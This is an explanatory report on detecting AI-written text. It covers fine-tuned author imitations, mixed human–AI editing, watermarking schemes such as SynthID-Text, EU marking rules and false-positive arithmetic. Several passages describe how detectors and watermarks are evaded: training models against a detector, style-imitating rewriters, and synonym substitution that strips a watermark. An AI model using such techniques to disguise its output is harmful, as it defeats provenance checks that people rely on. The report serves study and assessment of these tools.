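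There were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, so the 3% represents one text, and the true rate could be as high as about 17%. That would still be a large drop from 97%.

The researchers also asked 28 people from the creative writing programmes and 516 other people with college degrees to choose between an AI excerpt and a human one, without telling them which was which. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the AI excerpt. The paper states the figures for fine-tuned models, and those for prompted models were calculated from its odds ratios.

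| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Other readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| Other readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted imitation if Pangram had given it a high score. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of this link. Pangram and the trained writers were apparently reacting to some of the same habits, and fine-tuning removed many of them. The other readers didn't mind those habits, and slightly preferred the models' writing to the human writers' even before fine-tuning.

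The result fits the explanation that post-training gives chatbots their recognisable style. Fine-tuning on novels trains a model to predict human prose again, much as prediction training did, and Xu and colleagues found that commercial detectors mostly classify a base model's text as human. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of only $81 per author.

GPT-4o and the 2025 versions of the detectors are now obsolete. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested only short literary excerpts, and a whole novel would give a detector much more text to analyze. The result also doesn't establish that the fine-tuned text was statistically close to the authors' own. Two detectors failed to find a difference, but a detector trained on examples of fine-tuned writing might find one.

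### Style that survives the disguise

At least one experiment found a difference in style between human and AI text even when the AI text had fooled other detectors. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained small open models to write Reddit comments that Fast-DetectGPT would rate as human. The training lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, but the AUROC of a detector that compares writing styles fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

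The style detector had an advantage because the researchers had given it 100 samples of the original model's writing. To see whether the samples alone explained its success, they gave the same samples to a detector that compares meaning instead of style. That detector scored only 0.67 before the training and 0.66 after. When the researchers then trained the models against the style detector itself, its AUROC fell only to 0.96.

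Rivera Soto and colleagues explain this by the fact that people don't share a single style. A model that learns only to avoid looking like a machine has no particular person's style to imitate, so it keeps much of its own. If they are right, a disguise should work better when it imitates one person's style. To test this, they built a system to rewrite text so that it would both match a chosen author's style and escape detection. The system evaded all nine detectors they tried, including the style detectors, when each was given only one short text.

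Detectors could again identify the disguised text when they averaged their scores over several texts from the same source. Five texts were enough for blog posts, which were unlike the Reddit comments the disguising system had trained on. For Reddit comments, the detectors needed about 50. Chakraborty and colleagues described this accumulation of evidence in 2023, and it occurred here even though a single text provided almost no evidence.

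The researchers recommend judging a body of work instead of a single document, and note that schools keep students' earlier essays and websites keep users' posts. That would help against an account that posts only disguised AI text, but less against a student who disguises one essay and writes nine others honestly, because averaging the scores would dilute the disguised essay's score. A teacher could still compare that essay with the other nine, but a system that imitates a chosen author could imitate the student.

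None of the nine detectors was a commercial product, and the models were much smaller than leading chatbots. The experiment therefore can't show how Pangram or GPTZero would have done.

### Where the 2023 argument still applies

General progress in AI has not eliminated the difference between human text and chatbots' ordinary writing, but people who disguise AI text are trying to eliminate it and have had some success. Sadasivan and colleagues' argument still largely applies to disguised text.

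It is harder to say how much the distance has shrunk, because a detector's error rates set only a minimum for it. Pangram's results in Epoch AI's test put that minimum at roughly 0.75 for imitations of scientists and about 0.5 for Gemini's imitations, based on 33 texts. If the true distance were 0.5, no detector could have an AUROC above 0.875.

A better detector can raise these minimums. In Huang and colleagues' test, Pangram's own labels caught 69% of the AI prose in research papers, while a classifier trained on such papers caught 92%, so the text was more distinctive than Pangram's result suggested. For the fine-tuned excerpts, Pangram's 3% gives a minimum close to zero, so the true distance could be almost anything.

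Detectors keep changing, so a disguise's chance of working depends partly on how long it has to go undetected. A fake product review only has to pass until customers have read it, but a thesis stays on file, where later detectors may flag it.

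## Text written partly by a person and partly by a model

In an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, about two-thirds of the writing requests asked the model to change, criticise or translate the user's own text rather than produce a new one (cited in *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025). Neither "human-written" nor "AI-generated" describes the resulting text well.

### One paragraph, five ways

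In this invented example, a student is writing about a swimming pool that has closed.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The student's draft | The council shut our pool in 2019 because it lose money every year. Nobody counted what it saved. My gran swam there three time a week for her hip, and since it shut she has needed a physio. |
| Grammar corrected | The council shut our pool in 2019 because it lost money every year. Nobody counted what it saved. My gran swam there three times a week for her hip, and since it shut she has needed a physio. |
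| Sentences smoothed | The council shut our pool in 2019 because it lost money every year, but nobody counted what it saved. My gran swam there three times a week to help her hip, and since the closure she has needed a physiotherapist. |
| Rewritten from the student's notes | When the council closed the local pool in 2019, it cited years of financial losses. What it overlooked was the pool's quiet value: for my grandmother, who swam three times a week to ease her hip pain, it was not just a leisure facility but a form of healthcare. |
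| Written from a one-line prompt | Public swimming pools play a vital role in fostering healthier, more connected communities. Beyond offering a space for exercise, they help people of all ages build confidence, reduce stress and form lasting friendships. |

Correcting the grammar changed two of the 38 words. Anyone with a grammar book would have made the same two changes, so no detector could identify them as a model's. Using a model to make them would still break a ban on all AI use, as well as the rules of a language exam, which grades grammar.

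In the smoothed version, 8 of the 40 words are new. One paragraph gives a detector little evidence, but an essay edited this way would contain hundreds of such word choices. Many teachers would allow this kind of editing, though a writing teacher might not.

In the version written from notes, the model chose nearly all the words, including a "not just… but" construction. A detector would be right to report AI wording here, although the facts and most of the argument came from the student. A history teacher might accept this, but a writing teacher would not. Changing the wording also weakened the argument, because the model left out the physio, the student's only evidence that the closure had done any harm.

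For the last version, the student supplied only a topic. Most rules for graded work would forbid this, and detectors catch this kind of text most reliably.

A student could also ask a model for an argument and then write it up without help. A detector that relies on wording should not flag the text, but a teacher who wanted original thinking might mind this more than a student using a model to smooth sentences.

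Universities' rules on AI depend on how students use it. Tulane University's *Why AI Detection Cannot Be the Foundation of Academic Integrity* lists uses that range from brainstorming and grammar to entire sections of text. Some break course policy, some are allowed, and others may or may not be allowed, depending on the instructor and the assignment. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, describes a type of assignment in which students may have AI draft text if they critically evaluate and modify it. A detector could correctly find AI wording in such an essay even though the student had followed the rules.

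### How EditLens measures editing

Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, a detector can look for the boundary between them. If a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, both have contributed to every sentence, and nobody can sensibly attribute each word to one or the other. Their trained detector, EditLens, is designed for the second kind and estimates how much AI has changed a text. Three of the four authors worked at Pangram Labs, which now uses the method in its commercial detector.

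The developers trained it in five steps:

1. Take a human text from before ChatGPT, such as a review or a news article.
2. Have a language model edit it, following one of 303 instructions such as "Make this more descriptive" or "Make this an A paper".
3. Measure the distance d between the original and the edited version. One method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists. Identical texts have a distance of 0.
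4. Convert the distance into a target score, (d − 0.03)/(0.15 − 0.03). Distances below 0.03 count as 0 and distances above 0.15 count as 1.
5. Train a neural network to predict this target from the edited text alone, since a teacher or editor will not have the original.

An edit with a distance of 0.09 therefore gets a target of 0.5. The lower cut-off, where a text starts to count as AI-edited, is partly a matter of judgement, because the researchers chose it by looking at edits and deciding which were too small to affect authorship, such as an added comma. They set the upper cut-off where it best separated the heaviest edits from texts a model had written from scratch.

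This scheme doesn't cover cases like the student's notes. EditLens was trained on finished human texts and edited versions of them, but when someone gives a model only notes, there is no finished human text from which to measure the output's distance.

The score responds specifically to AI editing. One round of AI editing raised it by an average of 0.38 for human texts but lowered it by 0.05 for AI-written texts. When people edited AI text, the score fell by an average of 0.33. The researchers tested nine standard commands in the writing assistant Grammarly. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest.

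EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero. The comparison favours EditLens, because the researchers tuned its thresholds on texts from the same collection, while GPTZero used its own definition of "mixed". On unfamiliar material, EditLens's average F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, fell from 0.904 to 0.866 for emails and to 0.850 for text from a model it had not trained on.

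### What the score cannot recover

EditLens can't reconstruct the original, so its best possible prediction, as Thai and colleagues explain, is the average amount of editing over all the ways the text could have come about. Suppose half the essays in a certain polished style come from careful writers who used no AI, and half from writers who had a model rework everything. If nothing in the wording separates the two groups, then even with more training the best prediction for every essay is 0.5, which is wrong for all of them.

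The choice of distance measure also determines what counts as editing. The researchers' other measure is based on phrases in the edited text that have no close counterpart in the original. If a model cuts an essay in half without adding anything, every remaining phrase has a counterpart, so the measure records no editing, even though deciding what to cut can matter more than choosing synonyms.

A single score also doesn't show where the editing happened. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) splits the total into two factors, the share of words affected and the average strength of the changes. The total is 0.2 if a model lightly alters 80% of the words, at a strength of 0.25, or if it completely replaces 20% of them. A student who had a model smooth every sentence could therefore get the same score as one who pasted in a generated conclusion.

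Their detector therefore scores each word. A randomly chosen edited word scored higher than a randomly chosen unedited one 88.5% of the time, which is accurate enough to show roughly where a model was used but too unreliable to settle whether a particular phrase came from one. The overall score hardly changed when one person edited another's writing.

Text edited by a model may not fall between human and generated text in style. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared 273,420 edited texts with human and fully generated ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary and more even word use than human text. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and made word use less even. It most clearly changed lexical density, usually defined as the share of words that carry content, which had helped little in recognising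 generated text. The researchers used open models that are now well behind the best chatbots, so the details may differ for newer ones. But a detector trained to recognise only fully generated text could plausibly miss a lot of editing.

### Judging ideas separately

Some researchers now ask separately who wrote the words and who had the ideas. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) put both questions to 72 language models. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on a sample of 860 documents. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a person 99.3% of the time but recognised the AI prose only 81.2% of the time.

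Some of those misses depend on how AI prose is defined. The researchers counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, and in one of their datasets the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's detector labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold, so the researchers did not score it on these documents.

The results were much less consistent for stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 50 such stories. A teacher who cares mainly about original ideas can't yet rely on this kind of test.

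### How often mixed text gets the wrong label

Adding categories for AI assistance to a detector makes false accusations more likely if an institution treats every category as misconduct. According to Pangram, version 3 of its detector labelled 0.0064% of human-written essays "fully AI-generated", or about one in 16,000. It labelled another 0.14% "lightly AI-assisted" and 0.013% "moderately AI-assisted". Counting all three labels as AI use raises the false positive rate to 0.16%, or about one essay in 630, which is 25 times the rate for "fully AI-generated" alone.

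*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a similar pattern in application essays written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labeled these essays "AI". But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts. Pangram's rate also rose a lot when they counted "mixed" labels. Most applicants submit several essays, so an honest applicant's chance of having at least one flagged is higher than the rate for a single essay.

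Pangram's detector misses heavy AI editing far more often than it falsely labels AI-polished writing as fully AI-generated. In the company's own testing, it labelled heavily AI-edited student essays fully human 41% of the time. For student writing polished with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini, Kharisma gives company figures showing that Pangram 4 called 0.01% fully AI-generated, down from 0.18% for the previous version.

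Companies choose how to balance false positives against false negatives. Emi and colleagues write that they tuned Pangram 3.1 to make false positives a fifth as likely as false negatives. Turnitin told Luckhurst that it does not report an AI share below 20% (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*). The company was responding to a small study in which its detector repeatedly got the AI share of mixed essays wrong, and it said that essays with more AI writing did receive higher scores. The percentage can therefore rank essays roughly, but it is not exact enough to enforce a rule such as "no more than 30% AI".

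### Two readings of a light edit

The Notre Dame study by Karr and colleagues, which also tested a humanizer, seems to show the opposite problem, with detectors flagging too much edited text. In one condition, Gemini 3 Flash received only a published abstract and rewrote it. The table shows how many abstracts scored 0.5 or higher before any humanizing.

| Abstracts published | Pangram 3.2: originals | Pangram 3.2: rewrites | GPTZero: originals | GPTZero: rewrites |
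|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | 0% | 64.4% | 0% | 37.6% |
| 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 80.1% | 8.9% | 48.5% |

The researchers interpret these results in two ways, and which one applies depends on an institution's rules. If the rules treat the rewrites as AI text, the flags are correct, and Pangram missed 36% of the older rewrites and 20% of the newer ones. If the rules treat them as the scientists' own work with some help, every flag could lead to an unfair accusation.

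The paper's abstract leans towards the second reading and describes the rewrites as a stand-in for help that guidelines allow. That is hard to accept because Karr and colleagues told Gemini to rewrite each abstract "to sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. Such a rewrite is closer to the smoothed or rewritten paragraph about the pool than to the one with corrected grammar. They acknowledge that they did not test grammar correction alone, so their figures don't show that correcting grammar would get a student flagged.

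The flags on recent originals are ambiguous too, because some of the scientists may have used AI to write them. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts but 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts. If some originals already contained AI wording, that may partly explain why Pangram flagged more of the recent rewrites.

### Who chose the words

Mislabelling mixed text does the most harm when software acts on the label without asking the writer. LessWrong screens posts automatically, and after a disputed rejection there, Pangram's chief executive said in December 2026 that mixed text was the company's biggest priority for improvement. Pangram Labs also reported in May that its previous version had sometimes labelled long, entirely AI-generated documents as mixed, because it misclassified the later parts as human writing.

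In another case that year, the provost of Dartmouth College said that AI had been used for language refinement. That could mean anything from smoothing a paragraph to rewriting every sentence. A detector's finding of AI wording would be consistent with the provost's statement, but it could not confirm that the ideas were the writer's own. Drafts and a revision history could help show how much of the wording AI changed and whose ideas they were.

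Critics think these labels mislead even when the detector works. *Heads we win, tails you lose*, a 2026 article on AI detectors in education, calls the choice between human and AI-generated "a false dichotomy that ignores work created with, not by, AI". Someone who spent a week on an argument and had a model rewrite it can get the same label as someone who typed a one-line prompt.

The opposing view is that the label correctly identifies who chose the words. Karr and colleagues' results support this view, since Pangram's scores separated originals from rewrites with an AUROC of 0.98 on the older abstracts. The wording itself also matters to a writing teacher, or to a reader who wants to hear from a particular person.

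This second view better describes what detectors measure, but "AI-generated" is a poor name for it because most people will take the phrase to include the ideas. "Mostly AI wording" would be more accurate, though it wouldn't show whether the writer had broken a rule. The same question arises when a conference rejects a paper over AI use or when a watermark turns up in text that a model only proofread.

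Detector companies don't apply the principle consistently either. When someone puts their own writing through Google Translate, the software chooses every word. Version 3.3 of Pangram Labs' detector flagged such text slightly more often than before, and the company counted those flags as false positives. It said it was still experimenting with how to report translation.

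## Text that is marked when it is written

A company that runs a language model can make the model's text identifiable by adding a watermark as the model generates it. Trained detectors rely on differences in style between machine text and human writing, but a watermark could work even if the model wrote exactly as people do.

### A difference that only the key reveals

According to the theorem by Sadasivan and colleagues, the less AI and human text differ, the less accurate a detector can be. A watermark adds a difference that only someone with a secret key, a number the company used when generating the text, can detect. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, gives a simplified example from Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's report on its watermark. A model is completing "The weather today is very", and "warm" and "cold" are equally likely. Half of all possible keys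 raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. To someone without the key, the two words still look equally likely, because the probabilities average to 50% across all keys.

Suppose a passage contains 100 such choices, the key favours one word in each, and people choose evenly between the two words. A person's passage will contain about 50 favoured words, and the model's about 70. A key holder who flags every passage with at least 60 will wrongly flag about 3% of human passages and miss about 1% of the model's. The total variation distance is about 0.96 for the key holder, but zero for anyone else judging a single passage. The theorem still holds, but it no longer rules out detection by the key holder.

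The 2023 forecast was one reason to develop watermarks. Fairoze, Garg and Jha, who worked on a watermark that anyone could check, expected other detectors to make many mistakes "as generative models improve". Dathathri, See and colleagues wrote more cautiously in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) that the differences between human and machine text "may diminish". Their paper describes SynthID-Text, the watermark Google DeepMind developed for the Gemini chatbot.

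### How the key chooses the words

Anthropic traces this family of watermarks to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who in 2022 proposed using the key and the preceding words to compute the pseudorandom numbers used to choose each token, so that anyone with the key can recompute them. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The game is the same for the players, but someone who knew pi could later recognise the sequence of moves.

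Aaronson's method has three steps:

1. Combine the key with the last few tokens, and use the result to compute a pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Raise each r to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that token.
3. Write the token with the highest result.

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.7. The results are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Over many different contexts, this rule picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require, but the tokens it picks tend to have a high r. When two tokens are equally likely, the rule picks the one with the higher r, which averages 0.67, while the r of tokens chosen by a person without the key would average 0.5.

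This rule always picks the same token for a given key and preceding tokens, so everyone who sends the same request could get the same answer. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, still uses the rule but secretly switches between sets of keys from one request to the next. OpenAI's method, textGrain, leaves part of each choice to chance and limits how much of that randomness the watermark can use up.

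SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament:

1. Combine the key with the previous four tokens to make a seed.
2. Use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a pseudorandom value of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. Draw candidates from the model's usual probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and the same token can appear more than once.
4. Pair the candidates at random. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and chance settles ties.
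5. Repeat with the winners, using the next round's values, until one token is left. Write that token.

Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. Drawing candidates for that many would mean drawing more than a billion for each token, but software can compute the effect on the probabilities directly. One round changes a token's probability from p to p(1 + g − G), where g is the token's own value and G is the combined probability of all tokens with a value of 1. If "overcast" starts at 60% and "grey" at 40%, there are four equally likely cases:

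| Value of "overcast" | Value of "grey" | New probability of "overcast" | New probability of "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 64% |

Averaged over the four cases, the chances of picking the two words are still 60% and 40%, so the watermark doesn't change how often the model picks each one. But 62% of the time, the winning word has a value of 1, compared with 50% for a word that someone picks without the key.

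In general, the first round raises the average value from 0.5 to 0.5 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two independent draws from the model would give the same token. In this example C is 0.52. If only one next token is possible, C is 1 and the average stays at 0.5, because the key can't affect the choice. Later rounds usually add less, because earlier rounds have already made the choice less random. After a round that raises the probability of "overcast" to 84%, the next round raises its own average from 0.5 to only 0.57.

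### Checking a text

To check a text, the detector recomputes the values from the key and the text, without using the language model. In the simplest version of the test, it averages them:

Score = (1/mT) Σ g

Here m is the number of rounds, T is the number of tokens, and the sum covers every token's value in every round.

In text written without the key, each value is like the toss of a fair coin. With 30 rounds and 400 tokens there are 12,000 values, which should average 0.5. The standard deviation of one value is 0.5, so the standard deviation of the average is 0.5/√12,000, or about 0.0046. A text that averages 0.52 is about 4.4 standard deviations above the average expected by chance. The next table shows how strong the evidence from the same average is at different text lengths.

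| Tokens | Standard deviation of the average | Distance of 0.52 from 0.5, in standard deviations | Chance of scoring that high without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0091 | 2.2 | 1 in 70 |
| 200 | 0.0065 | 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 400 | 0.0046 | 4.4 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 800 | 0.0032 | 6.2 | 1 in 3.5 billion |

These figures assume that all the values are independent. Repetition breaks that assumption, because the same five tokens in a row always produce the same values for the last of them. A 400-token song lyric made of one 100-token verse sung four times contains only about 3,000 separate coin tosses. An average of 0.52 would then occur by chance about once in 70 such texts, not once in 170,000. Detectors can reduce this problem by counting each repeated sequence only once. The *Interactive watermark detector*, an online demonstration of two earlier methods, does this. SynthID-Text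 also leaves a token unmarked when the four tokens before it repeat an earlier sequence in the same answer, because repeating the same bias can damage the prose.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier design with a similar test. Before each token, the key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the watermark makes the green ones more likely to be chosen. The detector counts the green words and flags a text if the count is more than four standard deviations above the number expected by chance, which should happen in about 3 in 100,000 human texts. Unlike SynthID-Text in its standard setting, this design distorts the model's probabilities, so a stronger mark can make the writing worse.

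A watermark's randomness comes from its key, so the designer can calculate the false positive rate in advance instead of measuring it on human texts. Bender's worry about contaminated test data therefore doesn't apply to that calculation, but the calculation's accuracy depends on the assumption of independence.

### From Gemini to a legal duty

Google DeepMind announced its text watermark in May 2024 (*Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*). To test whether the watermark made answers worse, the company had randomly sent some Gemini users' requests to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Google then adopted the watermark for Gemini. Bruce Schneier, who had predicted in 2023 that detectors would lose the arms race, thought Google's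 version "looks pretty good" (*Watermark for LLM-Generated Text*, 2024).

OpenAI was slower to release a watermark. By August 2024, one had been ready for about a year, but the company was divided over using it, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. Some ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less if its text were watermarked. OpenAI told TechCrunch (2024) that people could get around the method and that it might disproportionately affect some groups, such as people who don't speak English.

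Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act then made marking compulsory. Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and a guide by the Japanese company Timewell (2026) gives December 2, 2026, as the deadline for systems already on the market.

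The article doesn't require watermarks in particular. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts the available methods into five kinds, including watermarking. A company could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search for matches, but Dathathri and colleagues point out that this would mean storing every user's conversations.

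A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, according to Anthropic. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that had agreed to the rules, which exempt "very short text". Search Engine Journal reports that the code requires companies that watermark their output to give people a way to check for the mark.

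Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the mark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit marking to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 marked models, some released long before the law took effect. On six of them, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks tokens.

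OpenAI had supported the code in June, when its marks covered images but not text (*Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem*, 2026). On October 5 it announced that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming assistant Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers who build on its models can turn on the watermark anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. A month later, Timewell could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

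### How well the marks hold up

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, and 樊 both report company test results that support this description. The detector's threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate.

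| Text | Watermark found |
|---|---|
| Psychology passages of 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology passages of 400 tokens | about 95% |
| 400-token passages in the editing test, unedited | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

A calculation based on SynthID-Text suggests why modest editing weakens the watermark so much. Each token's values depend on that token and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil the check for five. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random leaves 0.9^5, or 59%, of the checks intact. The 400-token text that scored 4.4 standard deviations above chance would then score about 2.6, just above the 2.3 needed for a 1% false positive rate. Replacing 25% leaves 24% of the checks intact and lowers the score to about 1.0, which is unremarkable for human text.

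Detection rates were also "substantially lower" for mathematics, where a model has less freedom in its choice of words. Factual writing has the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, where the only correct word after "Principia" is "Mathematica". Code has to be exact too, although its comments leave some room for a mark. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks pairs of neighbouring tokens together to try to get more evidence from predictable text, and reports better detection across several models.

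Post-training makes watermarking harder. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can increase that certainty. The narrow style that helps trained detectors recognise chatbot text therefore leaves fewer token choices in which to embed a watermark.

The companies have published conflicting comparisons of their own watermarks with others. OpenAI reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" every other method it tried, including SynthID-Text. Two months later, Mistral reported that its method did better than both. With a false positive target of 0.1%, Mistral's method detected 91% to 95% of watermarked 256-token answers to test requests that Mistral chose.

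A good trained detector seems at least as sensitive as a watermark for ordinary chatbot prose, judging by Pangram's results in Epoch AI's test. A watermark should be more useful when someone asks a chatbot to imitate a particular writer. The request changes which words are likely, but the key still influences the choice among them, so the mark should survive a change of style that evades a trained detector. It is much less likely to survive a humanizer, which replaces the words.

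### Models without marks and checkers without access

A watermark identifies text only from companies that add one. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking would be difficult to enforce. Someone who wants to avoid detection can also use OpenAI's models through a service that has left the watermark off. A missing watermark is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the text. Researchers have found ways to remove watermarks and to forge them in text the model never wrote.

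Most people who want to check a text, such as a teacher with a suspicious essay, can't yet do so, because no public tool detects the text watermarks of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Anthropic offers its detector privately to selected organisations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and says it keeps the tool off the public web because of the risk of errors. Google has published the code for its text watermark, but Search Engine Journal found that the company's SynthID Detector accepts only images, video and audio.

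Each company has its own key, so if access were wider, a teacher who didn't know which chatbot a student might have used would need to run a separate check for each company. If ten companies each set a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors were independent, an honest essay would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false match. To keep the total near 1%, each company would have to set its rate at about 0.1%, which would make short or edited texts harder to detect.

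Even a correct match shows only that a model processed the text. Anthropic writes that its mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. In the invented example about the swimming pool, correcting the student's grammar changed two words, too few to leave a detectable mark. But if the student had written the essay in Polish and asked Claude to translate it, Claude would have chosen every English word, and the translation would carry the full watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that proofreading alone may trigger a match. This is more likely in a long document, where the corrections can add up.

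Neither company's mark identifies the user or reveals the conversation, so a match can't show what the person asked for or what they supplied.

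## What a positive result proves about one text

When a detector flags a student's essay, the probability that AI wrote it depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of the essays being checked that are AI-written.

### From error rates to a probability

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 98% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 20% of the essays are AI-written, the detector correctly flags 1,960 of those 2,000 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 8,000. If only 1% are AI-written, it correctly flags 98 essays and wrongly flags 99, so a flagged essay is about equally likely to be AI-written or human-written. The table adds a detector with a false positive rate of 0.01%.

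| AI-written essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flagged essay is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1% | 1,960 | 80 | 96% |
| 100 (1%) | 1% | 98 | 99 | 50% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 0.01% | 1,960 | about 1 | 99.96% |
| 100 (1%) | 0.01% | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

With b for the base rate, c for the share of AI texts caught and f for the false positive rate, the last column is

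bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

The same result is easier to use when stated as odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by c/f, which is 98 for the first detector and 9,800 for the second.

Nobody knows the base rate exactly, but the share of texts flagged helps in estimating it. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags about 1% of a school's essays, all of those flags could be wrong. *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026) reports figures from LessWrong, a forum that screens posts with Pangram. In samples of 80 posts each from 2026, Pangram flagged 74% of posts by new users and 6% of posts by established ones. If its false positive rate were 1%, about one in 300 flags on new users' posts would be wrong, compared with about one in six on established users' posts.

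### When the average does not fit the writer

A false positive rate is an average over many writers, so it can be much lower than the rate for the one writer a teacher is judging. If a detector never wrongly flags 999 writers out of 1,000 but wrongly flags 10% of the remaining writer's texts, its average rate is 0.01%. For that one writer, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 9.8 instead of 9,800, so at a base rate of 20%, a flagged essay has a 71% chance of being AI-written. Over ten honest essays, the writer has a 65% chance of at least one flag. A second false flag would look like confirmation, although it would have the same cause as the first.

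Pangram is also more likely to wrongly flag short texts. Whitcomb quotes the company's own error rate of about 0.02% for texts of 50 to 99 words, roughly five times its overall rate. *Is Pangram useful?*, an unsigned web page, reports that Pangram wrongly flagged short passages by the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, an unusual writer, often enough that he would have been accused of cheating after a few dozen test answers of under 60 words. The page cites an advertised error rate of one in 10,000, so it probably tested a version older than Pangram 4. The company advises against using the detector on texts under 50 words, but a teacher grading short answers may not know that.

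Whether a human-written text gets flagged as AI can depend more on the detector than on the writer. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, ran human-written texts through several detectors. According to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised the texts as human, while some others got every text wrong. An accusation that cites only "an AI detector", without a name or version, is therefore almost worthless.

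### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence of unfair error rates is a 2023 Stanford study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. On average, the detectors they tested wrongly flagged more than half of the English-exam essays by non-native speakers, probably because a smaller vocabulary makes prose more predictable. Detectors can misjudge native speakers too. The blogger Janelle Shane put part of her own book through a detector from the study that had supposedly made no errors on native speakers, and it rated her prose "moderately likely" to be AI-written (Fortune (2023)).

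Those results are still widely cited, but they don't describe the best detectors of 2026. In Pangram's own tests, its detector flagged none of the Stanford study's non-native essays and only about five of 9,500 others by people writing in a second language. If the true rate is close to that, the detector has little of the bias that Liang and colleagues found. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives for non-native writing.

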